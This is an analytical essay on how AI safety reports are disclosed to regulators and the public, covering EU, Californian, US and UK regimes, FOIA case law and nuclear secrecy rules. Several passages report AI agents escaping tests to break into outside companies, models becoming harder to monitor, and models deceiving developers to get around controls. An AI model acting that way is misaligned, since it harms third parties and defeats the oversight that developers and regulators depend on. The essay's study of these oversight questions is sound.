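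A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI may clarify how these principles apply to AI. xAI is challenging a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company claims that publishing the summaries would take its trade secrets without compensation. Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act* explains that the law, passed in 2024, covers systems released since January 2022. xAI could also argue that it built some of its systems before it had notice of the requirement.

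In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI appealed, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The March ruling suggests that developers will have to identify particular secrets to win such a case, but it doesn't settle whether doing so would be enough.

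### The developers' case for strong protection

Developers can argue that a court can later restore a wrongly redacted paragraph but can't undo a wrongly required disclosure once competitors have read it. In the complaint quoted by National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give rivals a roadmap. SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care* reports a more concrete example from xAI, which said that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire the same data.

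Secrecy also encourages investment, because a company that spends millions on a better testing method may not do so again if every rival can copy the result for free. This argument is stronger for training data than for safety tests, because the public benefits when rivals copy a good safety test. A developer might still underinvest in testing if it bore the whole cost and shared all the gains, but legislators could address that by funding test development or delaying disclosure for a year or two.

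xAI also argued that consumers care how well a product works and not about the technical details of its training. Judge Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use such information. For catastrophic risks the argument is weaker still, since the people at risk include many who never use the product and have no experience of its performance to go by.

If the public-interest limit on redactions were vague, developers would have to guess what a court might later consider necessary to inform the public, and a wrong guess could result in a fine or reveal a secret. Cautious lawyers might advise them to put less in their frameworks. Hattingh accepts that developers would remain largely free to decide what to include, and he presents this as a reason why his proposal isn't burdensome. But this freedom might also make the proposal fail, because developers that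 fear losing a dispute over a redaction can avoid it by leaving the information out. A limit on redactions would therefore work best alongside a list of details, such as sample sizes, that every report must contain.

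## What do governments receive in confidence, and what do they do with it?

Some passages would be too dangerous or too valuable to publish even if a law specified what every report must contain. Developers can say that a government has read those passages, but the reassurance this gives depends on what the government received, which ranges from a full report to a summary sent on a schedule the developer chose.

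### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary promises, which ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* reproduces. They said they "will" be open with the public about how they manage risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also said they "should still share" more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments.

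The exception requires companies to weigh the public benefit, so commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify withholding information. But "should" is weaker than "will", and an American company could arguably keep the promise by informing only the US government, although people in other countries face the same risks.

A company can promise even less in its own framework. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says it "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety, and lists what this information "may include". With this wording, a company could share nothing without breaking its promise.

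### Three channels

Three channels give governments confidential material on more definite terms.

| | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | US and UK testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it gets** | Full model reports and incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Access to models and some safeguards |
| **When** | By the day of release, with a possible short delay | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Before and after release, by agreement |
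| **Is it complete?** | Yes, apart from what national security law withholds | No | Only as complete as the company allows |
| **Who may read it** | Staff, and outside experts who accept secrecy duties | Staff who need to know, and other public bodies for incident reports | Institute staff |
| **What it may publish** | Little, because confidentiality rules apply | A yearly anonymised report on incidents, from 2027 | Test findings, with or without the model's name |
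| **What it may order** | Access, safeguards, removal from the market, fines | Nothing, though the attorney general can sue | Nothing |

### The full report in Brussels

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* send the AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report contains all test results relevant to those risks and describes how the company ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Reed and colleagues found that public reports often lack these details. In the invented virology example, the AI Office should see the 70% score missing from the summary.

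The report must also set out the conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. All three reports that Reed and colleagues studied lacked something similar, a statement of what would have changed the decision.

The AI Office gets no guaranteed time to read the report before the public gets the model, because the report is due on the day of release. The company can send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has received an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company then sends an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it.

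Companies may redact these reports only where national security law requires it, but that law can be another country's. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If a similar order covered documents, the US government could decide what European officials read about an American model.

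Incident reports have shorter deadlines. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out procedures for investigating developers. The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, including the weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors did. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

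The regulation also lets the Commission challenge claims of secrecy. It can require a company to justify each claim and briefly describe each redacted passage, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an "overriding interest", after giving the company a chance to object. This procedure resembles the review that Hattingh proposed for American states, but it applies to documents in proceedings that could end in a fine. It mainly serves to let the accused company see the evidence, and doesn't open the AI Office's ordinary files to the public.

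### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Until then, it depended on cooperation. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their models' break-ins that summer.

By 1 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten of them, those with the most advanced models, received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa, 2026)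 describes the requests as binding. The safety questions covered the companies' use of outside experts to test models and their monitoring of models after release.

In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

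On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence, because some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and these models were still being tested when they attacked outside companies. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the break-ins could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers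 are right, the AI Office has the least power over a model before its release, when few outsiders know what it can do.

### Summaries in California

California's SB 53 deals more directly with models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this use, but they don't have to send the assessment itself.

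Because developers file on a schedule, the public can learn about a new model before the state receives a summary covering it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Suppose a developer files every 13 weeks, starts using a new model at a random point between filings, and announces it six weeks later. The chance of a filing in those six weeks is 6 in 13, so the public would hear first more often than not. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They would send some of the details, such as indicators of insider threats, to regulators in confidence.

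Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers a stolen or uncontrolled model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody may therefore not qualify, whereas in Europe developers must report a serious cyberattack within five days.

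The office may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Its first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so Californians cannot yet learn from the reports the law requires what the office did with its first year of filings.

### Testing agreements in the US and Britain

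The testing institutes can try the models themselves, which a written report doesn't allow. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements. Neither body can use these agreements to stop a release or to demand a document that a company wants to withhold.

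Even so, they have got companies to fix problems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known type of attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute used unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards, and models with their refusals removed, to test the company's defences against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes.

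Much of the public detail about this work came from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing a successful partnership. The British institute published its own survey of AI trends in December 2025. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. For one kind of biological misuse, this took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, which shows that safeguards can improve a great deal. The survey doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell which company made the improvement.

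### Is government access a substitute for public detail?

A government can make up for a thin public report only if its staff understand the material, have time to study it, can act on it and are free to do so. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

Europe has some of the expertise. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, and the office can also consult a panel of scientists. But about ten companies receive safety requests, so there are only about four safety staff per company, and they have other duties. Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes a high level of expertise and enough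 time.

The European system's weakest point is its slowness. The AI Office receives reports only on release day, and it must give a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it. Almost five months after the July attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not confirmed any formal proceedings. It could act much faster by using its emergency power to block a model, but only if staff recognise the danger in time.

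The Commission has much stronger powers than the other bodies. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask it to use all its powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the Commission may not be able to tell whether a full report it receives in confidence is accurate.

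Political pressure could stop even a capable regulator from acting. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. When the Commerce Department renamed the American center, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A center with this task may be reluctant to publish a finding that would help the EU act against an American company, though the task isn't evidence that politics has altered any test result.

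The best argument for confidential access is that a regulator can ask questions the public can't. When members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had found all the break-ins by its models, the company could leave the question unanswered. The Commission, which asked a similar question, could fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply. A regulator can also use such questions to obtain evidence that was never written into any report.

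However, regulators have to know enough about a problem to ask about it. Virkkunen told ECO that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own AI agents are doing, and a company can't report a problem in a confidential filing if it has missed the problem, as Anthropic missed the gap in its filters. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, so less public information could also leave regulators with fewer leads.

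## Can the public obtain AI safety documents from regulators?

When a developer gives a government its full safety report, public records law generally covers the government's copy, so members of the public can request it. In the four systems compared below, they would probably get little of it. But the government has to give reasons for a refusal, and someone other than the developer can check those reasons.

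### How a request tests a redaction

A requester describes the records they want and usually doesn't have to explain why. The agency searches its files and checks what it finds against a list of exemptions, which are the legal grounds for withholding records. If a document came from a company, the agency normally lets the company object to its release. The agency then has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages.

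A dissatisfied requester can usually ask the agency to reconsider and then go to an outside body, such as a court. In an American lawsuit, the agency has to justify what it withheld, usually with a Vaughn index, which describes each document and names the exemption claimed for it. The judge may read the documents without showing them to the requester, but often relies on the index and sworn statements instead.

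Readers cannot make a developer justify redactions in a report it publishes on its own website. In Anthropic's February report, for example, the entry for the seventh way of misusing a model reads only "[redacted]". If a federal agency held the full report, someone who requested it could make the agency justify the redaction, and a judge could read the redacted text.

Public records laws cover only documents the government holds. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text, but it stays with them, so the public can't get it through a records request to the state. A government tester who reads a report on the company's computers may not have a copy to release either.

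### One request in four systems

Suppose a researcher requests the full safety report on the model in the invented virology test. The public version omits the model's 70% score on ten hazardous questions, which would help readers judge the risk, and the workaround described in the model's answers, which could help an attacker.

| | US federal government | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
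|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who might hold the report** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably nobody, since the state receives summaries | AI Office | AI Security Institute |
| **First deadline for a reply** | 20 working days | 10 days | 15 working days | 20 working days |
| **Main obstacle to releasing the score** | Confidential business information | No copy | Commercial interests | Commercial interests, breach of confidence |
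| **Main obstacle to releasing the workaround** | The same, or classification | No copy | Public security | Safety, national security |
| **Can public interest outweigh commercial secrecy?** | No | Not for the documents SB 53 exempts | Yes | Yes |
| **Who can overrule a refusal** | Federal courts | State courts | EU courts | Information Commissioner, tribunals |

Agencies can extend most of these deadlines and often miss them. Anyone in the world can use the American and British laws, but the EU guarantees access only to its citizens and to people and companies based there.

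### The American exemptions

Exemption 4, one of nine in the federal Freedom of Information Act, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades many courts treated a company's information as confidential only if releasing it would probably do substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

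The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked how much each store took in food stamps. The trial judge found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered their release. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Justice Gorsuch (2019) found no requirement of substantial harm in the statute. He held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

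The 70% score would easily pass this test if the developer had shared it under a confidentiality agreement. Redacting the score from the public version also helps it pass, because the redaction is evidence that the developer keeps the score private.

A 2016 amendment, the foreseeable-harm rule, may restore part of the old protection for requesters. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The rule didn't apply to the *Argus Leader* request, which predated it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that an agency using Exemption 4 must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The harm no longer has to be substantial, but the agency has to explain it.

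An agency could probably explain how revealing a new testing method would help competitors, but it would have more trouble explaining how revealing the number of questions in a test would. The 70% score falls in between, since the developer might lose customers if it were published, mainly through bad publicity. Under the older test, courts didn't count embarrassment as competitive harm, and whether they would now is less clear. The government can also argue that the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without authorisation, prohibits the release anyway.

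The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for information that would endanger the public. Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and part of Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an exemption for personnel rules did not cover maps of explosives stores. An agency that held the unclassified workaround might therefore have to protect it as confidential business information, even though its real concern was biological weapons.

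### The Boeing 737 MAX files

The most relevant court decision on safety documents under Exemption 4 concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Most of the contributing causes involved MCAS, flight software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor reading. Boeing had assured the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS could activate only in an unusual manoeuvre. A Boeing employee discovered that it also activated at ordinary flight speeds, but the company did not correct its statement to the FAA.

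After grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software, manuals and training. FlyersRights, a passengers' group, requested the documents behind the FAA's decision. The agency found more than 100, released some, and withheld or redacted most under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. It had published a summary of its review, but the group's president, Paul Hudson, complained in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023) that independent experts still couldn't judge the plane for themselves.

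FlyersRights lost its appeal in June 2023. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Tatel (2023) rejected four arguments that could also come up in a dispute over an AI report.

FlyersRights first argued that the documents couldn't be confidential because the FAA and Boeing had promised openness. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The court found these promises too general. But both sides agreed that information loses its confidentiality if the government explicitly tells the company beforehand that it will publish it. An AI regulator could therefore announce, before developers submit their filings, which parts it will publish, such as sample sizes and human baselines.

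The second argument was that the FAA's own comments didn't come from Boeing, but the court let the agency withhold them where they would reveal Boeing's information. The same reasoning could also apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware. The center's explanation of how it got past a developer's filter may be exempt because it reveals how the filter works. The center has a weaker case for withholding its conclusion that the filter failed, though the developer could argue that the conclusion also reveals confidential information.

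FlyersRights then argued that Boeing's methods of showing that the plane met the rules were "secret law", which agencies may not create. Judge Tatel answered that methods Boeing had devised for its own plane bound nobody else, so they weren't law. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's own method of meeting a safety standard could stay secret even if the regulator had accepted it.

The group also argued that the FAA should have released more of the documents with the secrets removed. The agency replied that only meaningless fragments would remain, and Boeing said that even a table of contents would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. The court accepted the FAA's explanation. Anthropic's published contents list, which shows where an appendix was removed, may therefore reveal more than a company can be made to reveal under Exemption 4.

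Under the resulting rule, the public's need for a safety document doesn't affect whether Exemption 4 protects it. Protection depends on how the company treats the information and what the government has told the company. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021) reports that the trial court treated the documents' importance to the public as irrelevant, and two crashes and the company's admitted deception of its regulator did not change the outcome.

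The request still led the FAA to release some material that Boeing had wanted withheld. The agency's specialists reviewed Boeing's objections one by one, and Boeing withdrew the few they disagreed with. The company had claimed more secrecy than it could defend, and nobody would have found out if only Boeing had held the documents.

### What SB 53 takes out of the records law

California's Public Records Act would normally let people request documents that companies send to the state. The California Legislature exempted three kinds of document when it passed SB 53:

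- reports of critical safety incidents sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- what developers file about catastrophic risks from using their models internally;
- whistleblower reports from staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents.

The exemption covers whole documents, so the office doesn't have to separate harmless sentences from dangerous ones. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on public access. They wrote that these reports "may contain" information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not cite trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weaker reason to withhold entire documents.

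The bill originally required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Developers now send the state confidential summaries instead. An earlier version of the bill, listed in CalMatters' bill history, would also have exempted summaries of auditors' reports, but legislators dropped the audits.

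Some related records are not exempt under SB 53. A developer that doesn't want to file every three months has to tell the office in writing what schedule it will follow, and a journalist could request that letter to find out how often the company reports. SB 53 also doesn't exempt the office's general correspondence with developers, though other exemptions in the Public Records Act might cover parts of it.

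### Where the public interest counts

The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that the Commission wrote or received, including those in the AI Office's files. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, even if the public would benefit from seeing the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

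The workaround would therefore almost certainly stay secret, but the researcher could argue for releasing the score because people need to know when a model outscores virologists on hazardous questions. EU courts expect specific reasons rather than a general appeal to transparency, and those are hard to give for a score one has never seen. With marked redactions, the researcher at least knows there is a separate result to ask for.

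Article 78 of the AI Act is a further obstacle because it requires the Commission and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain, in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security. A developer would argue that this rules out disclosure. A requester could reply that the article requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001, and that the article doesn't expressly override the regulation's public interest test.

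In disputes over mergers and state subsidies, the EU's Court of Justice has tried to apply confidentiality rules and the access regulation together. But it has let the Commission presume that opening an investigation file would do harm, so officials can refuse a request without examining each document. If the courts extend this presumption to the AI Act, formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could make their documents harder to obtain. The courts might instead follow their rulings on drug data, which have let the EU's medicines regulator release companies' test reports. A requester who is refused access can sue in the EU's General Court, which can read the disputed document without showing it to the requester.

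Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The department can withhold information that would harm commercial interests, endanger someone's safety or threaten national security, but it has to weigh the public interest first. It can refuse outright if the information came from, or relates to, an intelligence agency such as GCHQ.

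The department can also refuse to release information it got from a company if the company could sue for breach of confidence. The act sets no public interest test for this exemption, but English courts won't enforce a confidence when the public interest in disclosure is strong enough, so the public interest is still weighed in much the same way. The exemption protects the developer's own report better than it protects the institute's findings, because the institute didn't get those findings from the company.

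In Britain, people who are refused a document can have the refusal independently reviewed without suing. After asking the department to reconsider, they can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, who can demand to see the withheld text and order its release. Either side can appeal to a tribunal, and in rare cases ministers can override an order.

A request for the 70% score is more likely to succeed under British or EU law than under the American act, but its chances may still be poor. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation, so the department could argue that publishing one company's results would lead others to withdraw. The Commissioner would have to take that argument seriously because it concerns the public interest.

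### A request that reached court

Few requests for government files on AI safety appear to have a reported outcome so far. One of those few is about the rules for reviewing models before release, not the safety reports themselves.

In August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, but described it only in general terms. According to the plaintiff's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis, then sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It wanted the unclassified records by the end of that month. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House said some details of the tests might be classified,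 and that a spokesperson added that details being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast them to everyone".

The government reached an agreement in September with those seeking records on its AI testing framework but still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government said in a letter of 30 October that all 60 pages are exempt and that it can't separate any part for release.

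| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

Earlier rulings give some support to the government's case for the 28 messages. Officials wrote the messages, but they say the names came from confidential customer lists, and the Boeing decision lets an agency protect a company's information in the agency's own documents. Justice Gorsuch also cites a 1965 Senate report that gives customer lists as an example of what Exemption 4 protects.

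The government's claim that the framework is an internal deliberation looks weaker. Courts generally don't let agencies use that exemption to withhold a policy they have adopted, and the White House had said the framework was finished. The secret-law argument that failed against Boeing's private methods is also more plausible here, because the government wrote the rules, though officials could answer that a voluntary framework isn't law. But the framework will stay secret if either of the other two exemptions holds, and judges usually defer to the government on classified information. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

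The index still shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials named trusted partners in messages to AI companies between June and September. It doesn't show which companies or models the framework covers. Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority for the framework, and the government offered only one record in reply, a draft executive order.

A records request can also recover what a government has stopped publishing. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the department removed the details from its website within a week. The department would struggle to argue that an already published announcement was confidential.

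### Do exemptions make companies more candid?

The main argument for exemptions is that companies tell regulators more when they trust them to keep secrets. Justice Gorsuch makes a version of this argument when he writes that Congress wanted to balance disclosure against other interests, which may include giving companies enough privacy that they cooperate with the government. The argument is strongest for the American and British testing institutes, which can't force anyone to share a model. A developer that expected newspapers to publish its 70% score could stop sharing such results.

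The argument for secrecy is weaker where the law requires a filing. The federal appeals court in Washington used to make it easier to protect information that companies gave voluntarily than information they had to provide. The Supreme Court saw no basis for this distinction in the wording of Exemption 4, but the distinction makes sense as policy, because a regulator doesn't need to promise secrecy to receive a document that the law already requires. Developers still decide how frank to be, though, and SB 53 leaves them a lot of room by requiring a "summary".

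The Boeing case shows that promises of confidentiality don't guarantee candour. Since at least 2007, FAA policy had forbidden staff to release a manufacturer's proprietary data without permission, but Boeing still misled the agency. Boeing might have disclosed even less without the policy, so this one case can't show that confidentiality is useless. Outsiders also can't easily test whether an exemption makes filings more candid, because the exemption keeps them from reading the filings.

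Critics argue that disclosure exemptions remove the last outside check on both the regulator and the company. Fierce Sensors' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* reports that some saw the secrecy as protecting an incompetent agency. A regulator that overlooked a warning in a company's file has its own reason to keep that file closed, and it can cite the company's confidentiality claim as a respectable reason to refuse a request.

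Whistleblowers, lawmakers and courts may still learn what most AI filings contain, so critics exaggerate when they say that regulators are the last to see them. California's legislature may see incident reports, for example, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The critics are nearly right about the summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53's provisions on sharing reports with other officials and on yearly public accounts don't mention these summaries, which cover models that the public may not know exist.

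California could narrow the exemption and keep most of its benefit for candour. The legislature was worried about public safety and the response to incidents, and neither is harmed if people learn whether a company filed on time, or whether it rated the risk higher in its latest summary than in the one before. The state could require the office to publish those two facts and keep the rest of each summary confidential.

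## How do nuclear regulators publish safety findings without helping an attacker?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and nuclear fuel plants, normally sorts information by the harm it could do, withholds the sensitive passages and publishes the rest. In 2004 it adopted a policy for two fuel plants much like that of California's SB 53, which keeps whole AI filings from the public because some passages might be dangerous. The NRC dropped the policy three years later, after secrecy meant to stop thieves and saboteurs had also hidden a serious accident.

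### Four kinds of nuclear secret

The American system has four main categories, which differ most in who decides what belongs in them.

| | Restricted Data | Safeguards Information | Sensitive unclassified information | Proprietary information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Nuclear weapon design, and the production and use of the materials for weapons and reactors | Detailed security measures at nuclear sites | Other details that could help an attacker | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
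| **Who decides** | Congress, by statute, until the Department of Energy declassifies it | The NRC, within limits set by section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act | NRC staff, under internal guidance | The company makes a claim and the NRC rules on it |
| **Who may see it** | People with a security clearance and a need to know | People with a need to know who pass a background check | Officials and others who need it | The NRC, and hearing participants who promise secrecy |
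| **How to challenge the label** | Ask the department to declassify it, or go to court | Records request, then court | Records request, then court | The same |

Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear information, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person using public sources, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from unclassified material. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional. The NRC lets people see Restricted Data held by companies it regulates only if they have both a clearance and a need to know. These restrictions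 may be one reason Anthropic hasn't published results from nuclear-risk tests of its models.

Safeguards Information includes details of how guards, alarms and barriers protect nuclear material. A notice in the Federal Register (2005), the government's official journal, says it is unclassified but people must handle it more like classified material. Section 147 requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed and lets courts review the agency's decisions. The NRC can add information to the category if disclosure could significantly raise the chance of theft or sabotage, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

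No statute specifically covers sensitive unclassified information. NRC staff may stamp a document "Official Use Only", but the agency still needs an applicable exemption to refuse a records request. For this purpose, its rules treat a company's security arrangements as commercial information. An agency might similarly have to withhold details of a biological hazard found by an AI model as a business secret.

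A company that claims a trade secret under section 2.390 of the NRC's rules must mark the passages and submit a sworn statement explaining how disclosure would hurt the company and how easily others could duplicate the information. Even if the claim is sound, the NRC must weigh the harm to the company against the public's right to understand the basis for the agency's decision. Hattingh's proposed limit on AI trade secrets would be similar. The nuclear rule's benefit to the public depends on how often the NRC rules against a company.

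Several categories can apply to one application. A joint venture of General Electric and Hitachi applied to enrich uranium with lasers, a technology whose details are secret. According to the NRC's *Application for License*, the public could still read the application, the safety analysis and the environmental report, except for the withheld portions.

### Reading a secret in order to object to it

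A licensing hearing lets an opponent read withheld material without making it public. The Atomic Energy Act entitles people affected by a licensing decision to request a hearing, but they have to show how the decision affects them and raise specific objections. That is hard if the evidence for an objection is in a passage they can't read.

In 2007 the NRC drafted procedures for giving people who wanted to take part in a hearing access to sensitive unclassified information and Safeguards Information. It also proposed that the commissioners could review disputes over access before the hearing ended. Under the procedures in later hearing notices, a person has ten days after the notice appears to ask for access. NRC staff then have ten days to decide whether the person probably has a right to take part and needs the material. If the staff refuse, the person can appeal to a judge. Anyone they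 approve signs a secrecy agreement and usually gets 25 days to file objections. Access to Safeguards Information also requires fingerprints and a background check, and access to Restricted Data requires a clearance.

This lets opponents scrutinise the agency's reasoning, and no AI law lets them do the same for a developer's redactions. But a local group has only ten days to find a lawyer and an expert, and those who read the material can't tell their neighbours what was in it.

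### Britain's design assessment

In Britain a company can ask regulators to assess a reactor design before anyone chooses a site for it. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, and the company pays for it. The company publishes its safety reports on a website with commercially confidential and security-sensitive parts removed, while the regulators read the full versions. Anyone can comment through the website, and the company has to reply. The regulators see the comments and the replies. They also publish their own assessments, so the public doesn't have to rely on the company's account of what the missing parts show.

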